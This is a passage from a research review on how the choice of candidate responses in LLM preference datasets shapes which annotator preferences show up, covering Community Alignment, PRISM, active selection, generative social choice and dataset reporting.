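Most of the results close to chance seem to have come from ties, judging by their standard errors. After SFT towards traditional values on samples from one model, the larger Llama's win rate had a standard error of only 0.3 points. Wins and losses without ties on 608 prompts would give about 2 points. If ties count as half a win, GPT-4o must have called a tie on about 98 percent of the prompts, so training had hardly changed how traditional the answers were.

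Ties also help explain the weaker results for secular-rational values. The smaller model's 70.1 percent after DPO works out to roughly 43 percent wins, 54 percent ties and 3 percent losses. The original model already leaned secular-rational, so it had less room to move in that direction.

### Why did training fail when some contrast was available?

Even if only 8 percent of pairs contrasted, a dataset of this size would have contained hundreds of informative comparisons. A simple model that measured traditional values directly could have learned from them. But the Llama models had to infer from whole texts which difference mattered, and many of the labels were probably noise. When candidates tied for best, the researchers picked one arbitrarily, so in a set of four equally secular replies, the one labelled as preferred was no more traditional than the others.

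The explanation must be somewhat different for GRPO, because GPT-4o scored the model's new answers directly. GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group of four answers. If all four are equally secular, they should receive similar scores, and nothing pushes the model towards traditional values. Fine-tuning on negatively correlated responses probably gave GRPO a more varied model to start from.

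The researchers didn't vary the number of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much additional independently sampled data would have been enough. They also measured coverage on the survey prompts instead of the PRISM prompts, so the actual share of contrasting pairs in the training data is unknown.

When GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak, models trained towards survival or traditional values on independent samples tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore often used stronger penalties with independent samples than with negatively correlated ones. This gave the negatively correlated samples an advantage, because a weaker penalty lets the model move further. But the penalty can't explain the whole gain. When the smaller model was trained towards traditional values, the penalty was the same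 for one-model samples and negatively correlated ones, yet the win rate was 51.2 percent with the one-model samples and 82.7 percent with the negatively correlated ones.

### What can one judge show?

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and evaluated the results. This is a reasonable way to test whether a set of candidates contains enough information to learn from. The target was whatever GPT-4o preferred, so a misunderstanding of traditional values on GPT-4o's part would not make that target impossible to learn. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.8 percent on the traditional dimension and 78.3 percent on the survival dimension, with half credit when only GPT-4o or only the researchers called a tie.

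The shared judge is a bigger problem for the positive result. Suppose GPT-4o labels every mention of family as traditional. A tuned model could learn to mention family more often, and GPT-4o would score that as success, though a religious user might see no improvement. Human readers, or a judge not used for the labelling, could test for this.

Zhang and colleagues consider the positive result weaker than the negative one because they tested only two dimensions of values. Their instruction asked for diverse values and their evaluation measured values, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same instruction would help a model learn preferences about humour or level of detail.

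In addition, GPT-4o chose between replies using only the target value, whereas a person who prefers traditional replies also cares whether a reply answers the question. People's choices would therefore contain a weaker signal about their values, and training might need more contrasting pairs to recover it.

Each training run also had a single goal, as if everyone wanted traditional answers or everyone wanted secular ones. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend deploying models tuned this way. They used these runs to check whether a model can learn a preference from training at all, which any method of serving different people requires.

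Varied candidates are not enough to represent a population. If 60 percent of annotators want secular replies and 40 percent want spiritual ones, more varied candidates will make the split visible, but a single reward fitted to everyone will still favour the majority. Given the proof in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, anonymous pairs also cannot show which preferences go together, however well the candidates cover each value. For example, they cannot show whether the people who want spiritual replies also want cautious financial advice.

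### What can existing datasets measure?

Developers who already have preference data can check which differences their candidates contain. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, separate two properties of a dataset. Its measurable preferences are the features on which paired responses differ. Its expressed preferences are the features that predict which response annotators chose. In their notation, the probability of a row of data is a product of three terms:

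P(prompt) · P(two responses, given the prompt) · P(choice, given the prompt and responses)

Measurable preferences depend on the candidate responses, so a developer can study them before paying any annotators. The annotators' choices between those responses affect the expressed preferences, but only for features that vary among the candidates.

The method has three steps:

1. Convert each response to an embedding and subtract one embedding in the pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes its input with a few active features, then finds recurring differences. The researchers used 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a typical pair.
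2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the difference in words. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the two sets of ratings agree better than chance.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

These few features improved on chance in predicting choices by about two-thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. The figure was 93 percent for Chatbot Arena but only 30 percent for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) data, so the method misses much of what drives choices in the HH data. Community Alignment annotators sometimes explained their choices in writing. Of the explanations checked, 60 percent matched at least one active feature, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

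Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing non-English prompts and prompts with objectively correct answers. The table gives one feature from each dataset. The third column is the share of pairs in which the feature was active, and the fourth is the estimated change in a response's chance of being chosen, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of features that predicted choices, out of all those with a reliable description.

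| Dataset | Difference between the responses | Pairs | Effect | Features that predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 | 7 of 22 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 | 29 of 31 |
| HH | Helps with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14 | 15 of 24 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging | 23% | +44 | 13 of 23 |
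| Reddit comments | Gives concise, direct advice | 19% | +31 | 12 of 25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | Fulfils a harmful request | 27% | −34 | 7 of 16 |
| Tulu 3, a mixture of training data | Gives a short, minimal response | 42% | −34 | 15 of 19 |

The last column doesn't rank the datasets by quality. It depends partly on size, because a larger dataset can detect weaker effects.

The comparison between PRISM and Community Alignment is the most relevant to how developers choose candidate responses. Both projects told annotators to talk about topics that reflected their values. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. On abortion or religion, one response might give information while the other declined to take a position. Community Alignment's responses were more uniform in style but differed more in content, such as whether they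 discussed social justice or whether they recommended a budget or luxury option.

Movva and colleagues think the different sampling methods are the likely cause. PRISM sampled independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment used negatively correlated sampling. The explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and models, and Milli co-wrote both this study and Community Alignment. The method can also miss rare differences. It found 24 distinct features in Community Alignment when set to 32 features and 72 when set to 128, so a feature's absence from the shorter list doesn't prove that the candidates never differed on it.

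### Did more varied candidates reveal minority preferences?

In Community Alignment, some responses promoted traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. This feature was active in 20 percent of pairs and raised a response's chance of being chosen by 17 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would make this kind of preference hard to measure. Another feature, offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details, was active in 27 percent of pairs and lowered the chance by 25 percentage points.

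That second feature combines two differences, so annotators may have rejected the spiritual content, the lack of practical help, or both. When a model writes four replies meant to express different values, the spiritual one may be less useful than the others, and spirituality will then look less popular in the data than it is.

The sustainability result seems to have a similar cause. Annotators seem to have rejected replies that raised sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. General hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about three-quarters of the annotators who gave a political position were centrist or left-leaning. When a beginner asked for help building a website, for example, the instruction to show diverse values led the rejected reply to begin with the environmental impact of the user's online presence. A reward model trained on such pairs could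 learn to penalise sustainability even when it matters to the question.

Because Community Alignment identifies its annotators, Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much people differ. They let the effect of each feature vary between annotators according to a normal distribution. Annotators disagreed most about format. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Cultural or spiritual reflections had an average effect of −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.21, which implies that about 11 percent of annotators favoured them. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices would learn only that replies with such reflections tend to lose. Among the demographic traits tested, the effect of these reflections varied most clearly with political orientation.

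Individual preferences were easier to learn from comparisons that contrasted strongly on the relevant feature. The researchers gave each annotator a separate weight for paragraphs and learned it from up to 16 of that person's conversations, which improved the prediction of later choices by up to 1.1 percent. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those with the strongest contrasts gave larger gains than choosing at random.

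### Models learn the differences that training pairs contain

Common differences between candidates can teach a model preferences that nobody intended. In Chatbot Arena, annotators usually preferred a response that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9 percent on a safety test where guessing would score 25 percent. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2 percent, with no significant loss on the other parts of the test.

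Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 200 training pairs. They did the same for 200 pairs of answers that a Llama 2 model wrote before and after DPO training. The two sets of differences had similar distributions, both for relevant qualities such as helpfulness and for irrelevant ones such as tone. Differences that were more common in the training pairs tended to show up more in the trained model.

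In another experiment, Huang and Goyal paired responses from Gemma 2 9B with responses from Mistral 7B and labelled the pairs in two ways. One set of labels came from a reward model, which preferred Gemma's response about 70 percent of the time, and the other always marked Gemma's response as better. A small Llama 3.2 model started with a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to general requests. Training raised this to 20.0 percent with the reward model's labels but lowered it to 10.3 percent with the fixed labels. Gemma's responses had consistent differences in style, such as more emojis, and models trained with the fixed labels picked these up. However, the version with fixed labels scored slightly higher on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

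In Huang and Goyal's tests, choosing pairs for similarity alone helped much less than also considering the gap in quality. They scored each pair by the gap in estimated quality divided by how much the two responses differed in wording and in probability under the starting model. Training Llama 2 on the highest-scoring pairs raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 12.6 to 22.4 percent. Training it on the most similar pairs, regardless of the quality gap, raised the rate to only 14.8 percent, because selecting those pairs removed most of the useful differences along with the unwanted ones.

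*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with responses scored from 0 to 9. Training worked best on pairs whose scores differed by two or three points. But the best prompts were those on which different models' responses received similar scores. Training on these prompts improved results by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with training on prompts where scores varied widely.

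Replies with similar scores can differ in content, so the finding about prompts need not conflict with the case for varied candidates. For example, a spiritual reply and a secular one could both score 8. He and colleagues suggest that prompts whose replies have similar scores make a model learn finer distinctions. For contested values, the most informative pair might therefore be two replies that are equally clear and practical but differ on religion. Both studies measured general helpfulness, so neither tested such pairs.

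## How can candidates be chosen so that more preferences show up?

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of human annotators in their training experiments. They also showed deliberately varied candidates to people and collected the choices in the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66 percent of the choices are in languages other than English.

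### How Community Alignment works

At each turn of a conversation, annotators picked one of four candidate responses. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts so that many people would judge the same responses. Annotators wrote the other openings and every later message. On the first turn, one candidate was the default Llama response and the other three were varied responses written jointly, so annotators' choices show how the varied responses compare with an ordinary one.

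The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour through a data-labelling platform, depending on their country and education. They explained 44 percent of their choices in writing. The median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to tell a stable preference from random error.

At least ten people judged the same candidates for 2,582 of the prompts, which is enough to notice a minority preference but not to measure its size. If 20 percent of people favour one of the four responses, at least one of ten annotators will pick it 89 percent of the time, though a single pick could also be an error. The standard error on that 20 percent is about 13 points with ten annotators. To measure the minority's size, a developer has to pool many prompts on which the candidates differ in the same way.

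### What later studies found

Later studies found disagreement among annotators in Community Alignment, though not always about values. Movva and colleagues estimated that annotators differed most over format. *From Preference Data to Personalization* sorts American annotators' comparisons by the kind of claim the user had made, and checks whether the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did. In about 63 percent of roughly 7,600 comparisons, the two responses agreed with the user equally, so annotators could not express a preference for or against agreement. The instruction to vary values had not reliably varied how much the candidates agreed with the user.

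Where the responses did differ, preferences went in both directions. When users had made a false factual claim, the chosen response was more agreeable in 29 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 19 percent. When they had made a debatable claim about themselves, it was more agreeable in 20 percent and less agreeable in 35 percent. The second result comes from only 89 choices, each of which yields three comparisons.

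Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on 25 random subsets of the data to predict each annotator's choices with and without that person in the training set. Predictions for unseen annotators were much worse for those with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave, which Zhang and colleagues ran to include more people with less education. They didn't differ from the other annotators in their English or their topics. They may want different things from a chatbot, or something about the second wave may have been different, but we can't tell which from the dataset.

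Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, tested whether the data could move a model towards a country's values. They tuned a Llama model on one country's choices and compared its answers on 900 dilemmas with that country's scores in GLOBE, a study of managers' values in 62 societies. The match improved moderately for India but not for Brazil. This result is weak evidence about the candidates, because Zhang and colleagues found that the five countries differ little, and because a national average hides the disagreement within each country.

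*MixDPO* uses the English part of Community Alignment as an example of heterogeneous preferences and the HH data as a relatively homogeneous control, noting that HH has no information about annotators' backgrounds. But missing background information doesn't show that annotators had similar preferences, so the contrast between the two datasets partly reflects what each recorded about its annotators.

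### Drawing on several models

The simplest way to vary candidates is to sample them from several models, as PRISM did. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk and colleagues also tried to keep irrelevant differences small by telling the models to stay under 50 words, so that participants wouldn't just reward length.

In the training experiments, using 21 models reduced the omission effect much less than negatively correlated sampling did. Using many models also lets a reward model predict preferences from which model wrote a response instead of from its content. Verhoeven and colleagues found that which model wrote each PRISM response was the strongest predictor of what their reward models memorised. The reward models favoured responses from models that people generally liked. They did badly when a participant chose a response from an unpopular model or when both responses came from the same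 model.

Recognising a good model has some use, because people do prefer it on average. But it doesn't help predict what someone with unusual tastes wants, and it stops helping once all the responses come from the single model a developer is tuning. The mix of models also determines how common each kind of response is, so adding or removing models can produce a frequency effect.

### Choosing the most informative pairs

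In active selection, a developer decides which comparisons among existing responses are most worth annotating. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) calculate how often to ask annotators about each list of responses so that the answers can be used to estimate a preference model as efficiently as possible.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) presents a method that chooses each new pair of responses based on the answers so far. It fits a model, computes a confidence interval for the difference in score within each pair, and favours pairs whose interval still includes zero, because either response could be the winner. For example, it would ask about a pair whose difference lies between −0.2 and 0.3, where the size is nearly settled but the winner is unknown, before a pair whose difference lies between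 1 and 5, where the first response clearly wins. Earlier methods would ask about the 1-to-5 pair first because its interval is wider. On both real and synthetic data, the new method learned more than earlier ones from the same number of labels.

Active selection assumes that everyone shares one set of true preferences, so it is poorly suited to finding minorities. Suppose 52 percent of people prefer the secular reply to the grieving user and 48 percent prefer the spiritual one. A developer who judged that pair by itself would need about 2,500 comparisons to be confident which reply the majority prefers, while about 20 would be enough for a 70-to-30 split. Active selection therefore concentrates on pairs that divide people evenly, but it treats the division as uncertainty about a single shared preference.

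Because active selection changes how often each pair comes up, it can also cause frequency effects when no single set of scores fits everybody. It can't supply missing responses, since it only picks among those that some model has already written.

### Letting participants write the options

Polis, an online platform that governments have used in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere, lets participants supply the options. They submit short statements about a policy question and vote on one another's. An annotation project could similarly invite annotators who dislike all four replies to write a better one, then show it to other annotators.

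Asking people to write candidate responses is the most direct remedy for omission, because each option comes from someone who wants it. The use of Polis in policymaking shows that this is practical, but it doesn't show how many preferences the procedure finds that a well-instructed model would have missed. Confident writers will contribute more than others, and ten people may submit near-copies of the same idea, which brings back the frequency effect. Replies written by people also look different from a chatbot's, so annotators may choose based on style. A model could rewrite every reply in one style, but this might blur what the author meant.

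Agarwal and colleagues used people's own views without asking them to write, by starting from the answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries gave to an international values survey. For each person and each group of related questions, a language model generated a realistic request, a reply that fitted the person's answers, and a plausible reply with a contrasting position. A second step expanded both replies into the style of a chatbot. This produced about 500,000 pairs.

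The pairs kept much of the information in the survey answers. From the replies alone, a classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent from the survey answers and 20 percent by chance. Agarwal and colleagues then compared a model tuned on these pairs with one tuned on Community Alignment. Evaluators in India found the first model's answers more typical of their country's values 62 percent of the time. Evaluators in Brazil did so 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

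However, the survey respondents never saw the replies, so the method assumes that someone who thinks obedience is important in children also wants a chatbot to recommend it. Even with contrast in the data, the DPO-tuned models differed across countries only about 18 percent as much as the countries' GLOBE profiles do.

### Writing for people whom no option represents

Generative social choice uses a language model to write statements for groups of people who don't yet have one. In the process that Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Social Choice*, participants first give their opinions in their own words. The model then does two jobs: it predicts how much a given person would value a given statement, and it writes statements for a given group. To produce *k* statements for *n* people, the process repeats these steps:

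1. Find a group of *n/k* people and a statement such that the least satisfied person in the group is as satisfied as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list.
3. Set those people aside and continue with the rest.

If the model does both jobs perfectly, the list has a property called balanced justified representation. Each statement is assigned to an equal share of the people it represents. No group of *n/k* people all value some other statement above a certain level while all valuing their assigned statements below it.

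In the example of the grieving user, if there are 100 people and four replies, each reply has to represent 25 people. Suppose 55 people want a secular reply, 30 a spiritual one and 15 a practical one. The process might write two secular replies and one spiritual one, and the last reply would have to suit the remaining 25 people (five secular, five spiritual and 15 practical) as well as it could. A group of 15 is guaranteed its own reply only if the list has at least seven. The process therefore keeps large groups from being left out and makes the number of replies of each kind roughly proportional to its support, but it doesn't guarantee anything to small minorities or address context effects.

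*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) showed that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's predictions and statements get worse. Its GPT-4o version represented people better than four simpler methods on four tests drawn from drug reviews and a Polis discussion. In both papers the list of statements is the final product. Using such a list as a candidate set would be a natural next step, but neither paper tests it.

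### Who writes and who chooses

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared several combinations of writer and chooser. Habermolt is a public platform where AI agents deliberate for users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, and can add a candidate statement when it thinks an important position is missing. All the agents rank the statements, and the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head majorities, picks the winner.

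The researchers applied ten methods to the same ten deliberations. Two judge models read each agent's profile and opinion and decided whether the winning statement represented that agent better than a baseline statement did. One model had written the baseline from all the opinions at once. The table shows how often six of the methods beat the baseline.

| Who wrote the candidates | How the winner emerged | GPT judge | Claude judge |
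|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, on the live platform | Agents' rankings, Schulze method | 62% | 93% |
| Agents, on the live platform | The same rankings, Bradley–Terry scores | 57% | 88% |
| One model, 15 statements with distinct policies | Agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry scores | 24% | 36% |
| One model, 15 distinctive minority positions | Agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry scores | 14% | 23% |
| Agents, each keeping to its own user's opinion | Agents' rankings, Bradley–Terry scores | 20% | 37% |
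| One model, a single specific statement | No ranking | 26% | 87% |

The source of the candidates affected the result far more than the counting rule did. Changing the rule on the live platform moved the result by five points, while replacing the live candidates with a model's 15 distinct ones lowered it by 33 points with one judge and 52 with the other. The two sets also differed in another way, because the live statements and rankings built up over weeks and the others did not. The judges also disagreed strongly about the single specific statement.

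The experiment also doesn't show that participants' representatives always write better candidates, since the agents that kept to their own users' opinions did about as badly as the model that wrote 15 distinct ones. A more likely explanation for the live platform's results is that its agents, which could see everyone's opinions, wrote compromises. A set of sharply different statements may contain none that most people would accept. That is a weakness when the aim is one statement for everybody, but sharp differences are useful for measuring where people differ.

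Having AI agents write the opinions also brings back the similarity it was meant to avoid. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 within a deliberation, compared with 0.649 when the agent had just interviewed its user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion.

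### Asking each person for more

Better questions can reveal more about people's preferences among the candidates they see. If the spiritual and secular replies tie, one comparison per person can't show whether half the population strongly prefers each one or everyone is indifferent.

Asking each person a second question can distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one. Suppose the developer also asks each person to choose between a spiritual and a secular wedding toast. If people are indifferent, each of the four possible pairs of answers will occur a quarter of the time. If they are divided, half will pick the spiritual option twice and half will pick the secular option twice. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for people whose preferences are weighted sums of features. One comparison per person identifies the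 population's average weights but not how much people vary. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, as does one comparison if people also indicate whether their preference is strong.

How a response's value is distributed across people matters to a developer who cares about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first response treats people more evenly. They also point to research on how long people take to choose, which can give developers a hint of how strong a preference is without asking an extra question.

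Asking for the best of three reveals something else that pairs conceal. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that pairwise results can't determine how many people rank each response first. They can only narrow the range. Consider two populations:

- Half the people rank the replies secular, practical, spiritual, and half rank them spiritual, practical, secular.
- Half the people rank them practical, secular, spiritual, and half rank them spiritual, secular, practical.

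Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, but the practical reply is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. Asking people to choose from all three replies makes the difference obvious.

Annotators can also say which responses they find acceptable, instead of naming only a favourite. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged each of 107 prompts, and at least two of them accepted more than one response on 79.4 percent of the prompts. Counting every widely accepted response instead of one winner per prompt changed which kind of response ranked first. With only three annotators, two acceptances can easily happen by chance. If annotators accepted each of three responses on a coin toss, more than one would pass on half the prompts. Still, the result suggests that a forced choice often records a slight preference among several acceptable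 answers, which fits the warning by Ghafouri and colleagues against treating every choice as a settled opinion.

None of these questions can measure a preference between responses that nobody was shown. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* explicitly assumes that the developer can produce a pair of responses differing in any direction. Without that assumption, the answers reveal only the part of each person's preferences that lies along the differences between the responses shown. People can reject every reply to signal that something is missing, and name it in a comment, but the developer still doesn't know how many others would have chosen it. The paper describes the remaining problem as "the engineering challenge of generation".

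### What deliberate variety costs

When a model writes a reply to represent a particular value, the reply can be worse. In Community Alignment, for example, one such reply answered a question about building a website with a remark about the environment. Developers can reduce this problem by limiting length, as PRISM did, or by rewriting all the candidates to the same standard, as Agarwal and colleagues did. They can also ask annotators to rate usefulness separately from overall preference. Filtering by an automatic quality score is riskier, because the scoring model may give religious replies lower scores for helpfulness.

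Varied candidates can also differ from anything the tuned model would write. A reward model may then be accurate on the training data but unreliable on the responses it has to score. Including ordinary responses, such as Community Alignment's default response, helps. Some mismatch is unavoidable, though, because a developer can't learn whether people want something new by showing them only what the model already writes.

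Learning that some people want spiritual replies doesn't ensure that they will get them. If a model writes such replies 4 percent of the time and β is 5, raising that share to 40 percent requires a score advantage of about 0.55. That advantage corresponds to winning 64 percent of comparisons, which a minority preference can't do.

Another objection is that giving every view a place exaggerates rare ones. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold an opinion and one who holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each side leaves nobody out, but it suggests an even split. In preference data, people's choices would correct that impression, since the rare view would lose most of its comparisons. But they wouldn't correct the frequency effect. In the earlier example of secular, spiritual and practical replies, a developer who tried to be fair by always showing one reply of each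 kind would end up ranking the spiritual reply first, although 55 percent of people prefer the secular one to it.

A developer who knows each candidate's kind can weight the comparisons to imitate a different mix of kinds. To imitate a mix of 48 percent secular, 48 percent spiritual and 4 percent practical replies, each comparison involving a practical reply should count a twelfth as much as one between a secular and a spiritual reply. The secular reply then leads again. Weighting can't make up for comparisons that never took place, so it is safer to collect too many rare responses than too few. Another option is a method such as Nash learning, whose ideal solution doesn't depend on the mix.

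Someone still has to choose the proportions for weighting and decide what counts as variety. Zhang and colleagues asked for "diverse values" and got replies that mentioned sustainability but often didn't differ in how far they agreed with the user. Agarwal and colleagues dropped 18 of the survey's 59 question groups because they weren't about how people ought to behave. They kept answers that many developers would leave out, so if a respondent thought bribery was justifiable, the dataset contains a reply defending it. Each of these decisions sets an agenda, as a school board does when it decides which budget to put to a vote.

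Ordinary sampling also limits which preferences can show up, and limits them more than deliberately varied sampling does, so declining to choose a definition of variety isn't neutral. Developers can make the choice less arbitrary by generating candidates under several definitions and checking whether the main results hold under all of them. Letting participants add options goes further, because they can then challenge the definition itself.

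### What should a dataset report?

Readers can judge these effects only if a dataset's documentation describes the candidate responses as carefully as it describes the annotators. The table lists the information they would need.

| Effect | What to publish | What readers could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The models, instructions, settings and filters behind the candidates; coverage of several values, with the error rate of whoever measured it; how often annotators rejected every candidate | Which preferences the data could have revealed |
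| Frequency | How often each kind of response appears and meets each other kind; groups of near-copies; the rule that selected the pairs | Whether the ranking survives a different mix |
| Context | The whole set on each screen, in its original order, even if training uses pairs | Whether a response does better beside some neighbours than others |

Coverage deserves the most attention because it is the only item that readers can't reconstruct from the annotators' choices. Developers can measure it in advance, using either Movva and colleagues' method or a judge model, and rewrite the candidates if an important difference is missing.

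*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each annotator's individual judgments and collecting several kinds, including ratings, comparisons and answers that people write themselves. It notes that HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, first appeared with only the average of five people's scores, and that a later update added the individual ones. The results of Verhoeven and colleagues are a reason to also record when and how each annotator joined.

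A single disagreement score is a poor substitute for the individual choices. Jiang and colleagues list several such scores, including the share of annotators outside the largest group and the share of annotator pairs who gave different answers. If ten annotators choosing among four responses split 5, 5, 0 and 0, half are outside the largest group and 56 percent of pairs disagree. If they split 5, 3, 1 and 1, half are still outside the largest group, but 71 percent of pairs disagree. Both scores would be zero if all four responses were secular and everyone picked the warmest, even if half the annotators had wanted a spiritual reply. A disagreement score therefore needs to be reported with a coverage figure.
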